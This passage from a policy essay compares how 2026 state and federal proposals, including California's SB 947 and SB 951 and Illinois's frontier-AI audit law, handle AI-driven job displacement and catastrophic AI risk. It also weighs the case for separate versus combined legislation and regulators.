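Public ownership of AI companies could give voters a financial reason to oppose a pause. If a public fund owned a tenth of AI companies worth $5 trillion, and a pause cut their value by a fifth, the fund would lose $100 billion, or about $300 for every American. A government that wanted the pause would have to explain the loss to voters who relied on the fund's dividend. Kelly's plan has a milder version of this problem, because taxes on AI usage and profits bring in less when companies sell less AI. But a pause would also remove some of the need for retraining, so the shortfall might not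 matter much. A public fund could avoid most of the conflict by owning shares in every industry, but it would then capture less of the gain from AI, which was the reason for setting it up.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Some actions may still serve both camps. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) argued that nobody has to choose between near- and long-term AI threats, and made three proposals. First, AI researchers should judge their work by its benefit to society instead of pursuing capability for its own sake. Second, they should do more technical research on safety. A drone built to target terrorists might kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to trade shares might attack people. In both cases the machine would do harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal, and researchers don't know how to prevent that reliably. Third, governments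 should develop policies for AI, which requires closer links with the people who build it. He attributed the weak links to computer scientists' lack of a tradition of policy work, libertarian attitudes in the industry and salaries that draw experts away from government.

His near-term examples are biased software, violent military robots and injuries from machines such as self-driving cars. They do not include unemployment, and his second proposal does not cover it, because a machine that replaces a clerk is doing what its buyer wanted. The other two proposals apply better to unemployment. A labour ministry and a safety regulator both need officials who understand AI, and a profession that asked whom its work benefits might look for ways to assist workers as well as replace them.

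In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose a way for people to cooperate when their reasons differ. They borrow from constitutional law the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical measure without settling their deeper disagreement. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems when the disagreement won't end soon. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

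Stix and Maas also drew on the history of other technologies. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems largely agreed on concrete policy goals, built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. By contrast, a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 reduced their field to a caricature. Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would see a divided AI community as a set of interest groups, just as the chance to shape policy was passing.

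Stix and Maas suggested four areas for agreement: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection against AI-made disinformation, and limits on technologies that let authorities shape what people perceive and value. They left out employment, although they expected job automation to become more disruptive as AI improves. A duty to report layoffs caused by automation would be a good addition. An economist would want the figures to plan retraining, and someone worried about disempowerment would want them as a sign of how far firms can do without people. The duty would also fit the value Stix and Maas placed on policies that would survive advances in AI, because it would be useful whether AI displaced thousands of workers or nearly all of them.

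They acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. Such an agreement can break suddenly, because nobody has worked out its limits. It is a stopgap, and it may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It can also rest on principles too vague to act on, such as "responsible AI".

A pause in frontier development shows how the first weakness might arise. A trade union and a group of safety researchers could campaign together for a pause. If independent tests then convinced the researchers that a new model was safe, they would have no reason to continue campaigning, but the union's members would face a more reliable replacement than before.

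### Separate laws in 2026

California and Illinois both passed laws in 2026 that each address only one of the two risks. California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September, covers software that scores or ranks employees. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the result with other evidence, and must drop the result if that person can't. The employee gets written notice and may ask for a description of the data the system used. The Labor Commissioner can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

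National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags a worker as a chronic absentee when she is on protected leave. The law should catch that mistake, but it doesn't stop an employer from deciding, after full human deliberation, to replace her with software.

A second law, SB 951, covers that case, but only by requiring employers to disclose information. Employers in California already have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, employers whose layoffs are wholly or substantially caused by automation must, from January 2027, say so in the notice and identify the occupations affected, the tasks they are automating and the type of technology.

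Illinois's SB 315 falls on the existential-risk side. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text that precedes final passage, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid a fee that depends on the findings.

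The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The developer sets the danger thresholds in that plan, so a company with lax thresholds could pass by following them. The Act doesn't cover unemployment, and its definition of catastrophic risk is almost identical to the one in California's SB 53.

Lawmakers had reasons for this separation besides any view on how the risks relate. The constitutions of California and Illinois both confine a bill to one subject, which gives drafters a legal reason to keep bills narrow. Illinois also had existing laws to copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonised, and predicts that they will work as a national standard because developers operate in all three states.

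Members of Congress face no such rule, yet most of their bills are separate too. Casar, for example, sponsors both the token tax and a ban on superintelligence, but put them in different bills. The supporters differ as well. Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes praise from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, who speak of skills, good jobs and a place for workers in decisions. Some employees of AI companies support the superintelligence ban. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present course, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

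The ban would still affect employment a great deal. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises the bill without listing any measures on jobs. But the bill defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to what full substitution would require. If the ban held, it would do more to prevent full substitution than any of the bills about work. The bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause companies could not train or modify covered systems or deploy unreleased ones. It does not mention a bar on using models already released. If there is none, the pause would give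 less protection against partial displacement.

### A joint proposal and the case against it

Six months earlier Sanders had tried joining the two. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, cites Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs and Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out" in the same list of warnings. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that did three things:

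- Require federal approval of AI products before release, to protect working families, civil rights and "the future of humanity".
- Ensure that workers gain from AI, including through policies to prevent job displacement and to share the companies' wealth.
- Ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, need local consent and create union jobs.

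The bill's logic is partly sound, because the supply of computing power affects how fast both dangers could grow, and the bill uses that supply to force action on each. But critics of joint packages would object that Congress could agree on safety reviews and still not meet the bill's conditions if it deadlocked over electricity costs. They would also object to the bill's ban on exporting AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Read literally, the ban would stop a country with excellent safety reviews but no law against job displacement from buying American chips for its data centres.

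Putting both subjects in one bill can also lose votes. Suppose 55 of 100 senators favour audits, 52 favour a tax on AI, and a simple majority is enough. Either measure would pass alone, but as few as seven senators might favour both. A combined bill would then pass only if many others liked one half more than they disliked the other. Legislators have long traded votes in this way, but they may drop whichever half has the weaker lobby. Leicht has a similar fear, that a broad movement would let extinction be dropped from the laws it won.

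Another objection is that job protection can be mistaken for a safety measure. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. A researcher worried about superintelligence could say the same, but McNerney was talking about software that managers use to monitor staff. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes another new California law, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. As long as clinicians judge better than software, the rule protects patients. If software became clearly better, the rule would protect clinicians' jobs at patients' expense, and clinicians could still defend it as a safety rule. If such rules expired after a fixed period unless legislators renewed them, somebody would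 at least have to check whether they still made people safer.

Developers' proposals mix the two risks less than they might appear to. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October that would require testing and independent evaluation of the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the bill would cover imminent threats of mass casualties or "severe economic harm". That phrase could include mass unemployment, but it more probably refers to something like a cyberattack on banks, since the government's power would be to block a particular model.

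### Which body should handle which risk

The state laws also treat the two risks differently. Under the Illinois text, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests because they could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. In California, employers give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and the Employment Development Department will publish summaries of the notices in which employers blame automation. Safety reports need to be fast and confidential, while layoff notices need to be public and early enough for workers to plan. One office could run both systems but would gain little from combining them.

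Labour departments and AI safety regulators both need to know what AI will soon be able to do. Labour departments can count the unemployed and pay benefits, but they have had little reason to hire people who can judge the next generation of AI. PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* describes a bill that would create an AI Workforce Research Hub, allow it to hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal civil service process, and fund forecasting. A safety regulator would need much the same forecasts, so the two could share a technical unit, which would make more sense than merging their powers.

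Putting both risks under one agency could give it conflicting duties. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power and also regulate its safety, and critics accused it of neglecting safety in favor of promotion. Congress abolished it in 1974 and divided its work. A department of AI would be in a similar position if it ran a public fund invested in AI companies while deciding which of their models to license.

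Congress is now arguing over which committees should handle AI. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the safety of frontier models and workers' welfare as separate priorities for them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions. Blocking the panel would at least leave labour bills with people who know labour law.

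Full substitution would fit badly into that arrangement. An unemployment office would notice it as a rise in claims, and an emergency agency might not notice it at all, because it could happen without any single incident. Whether people could keep their political influence once nobody needed their work is as much a constitutional question as an economic one, and the California and Illinois laws don't assign it to anyone.
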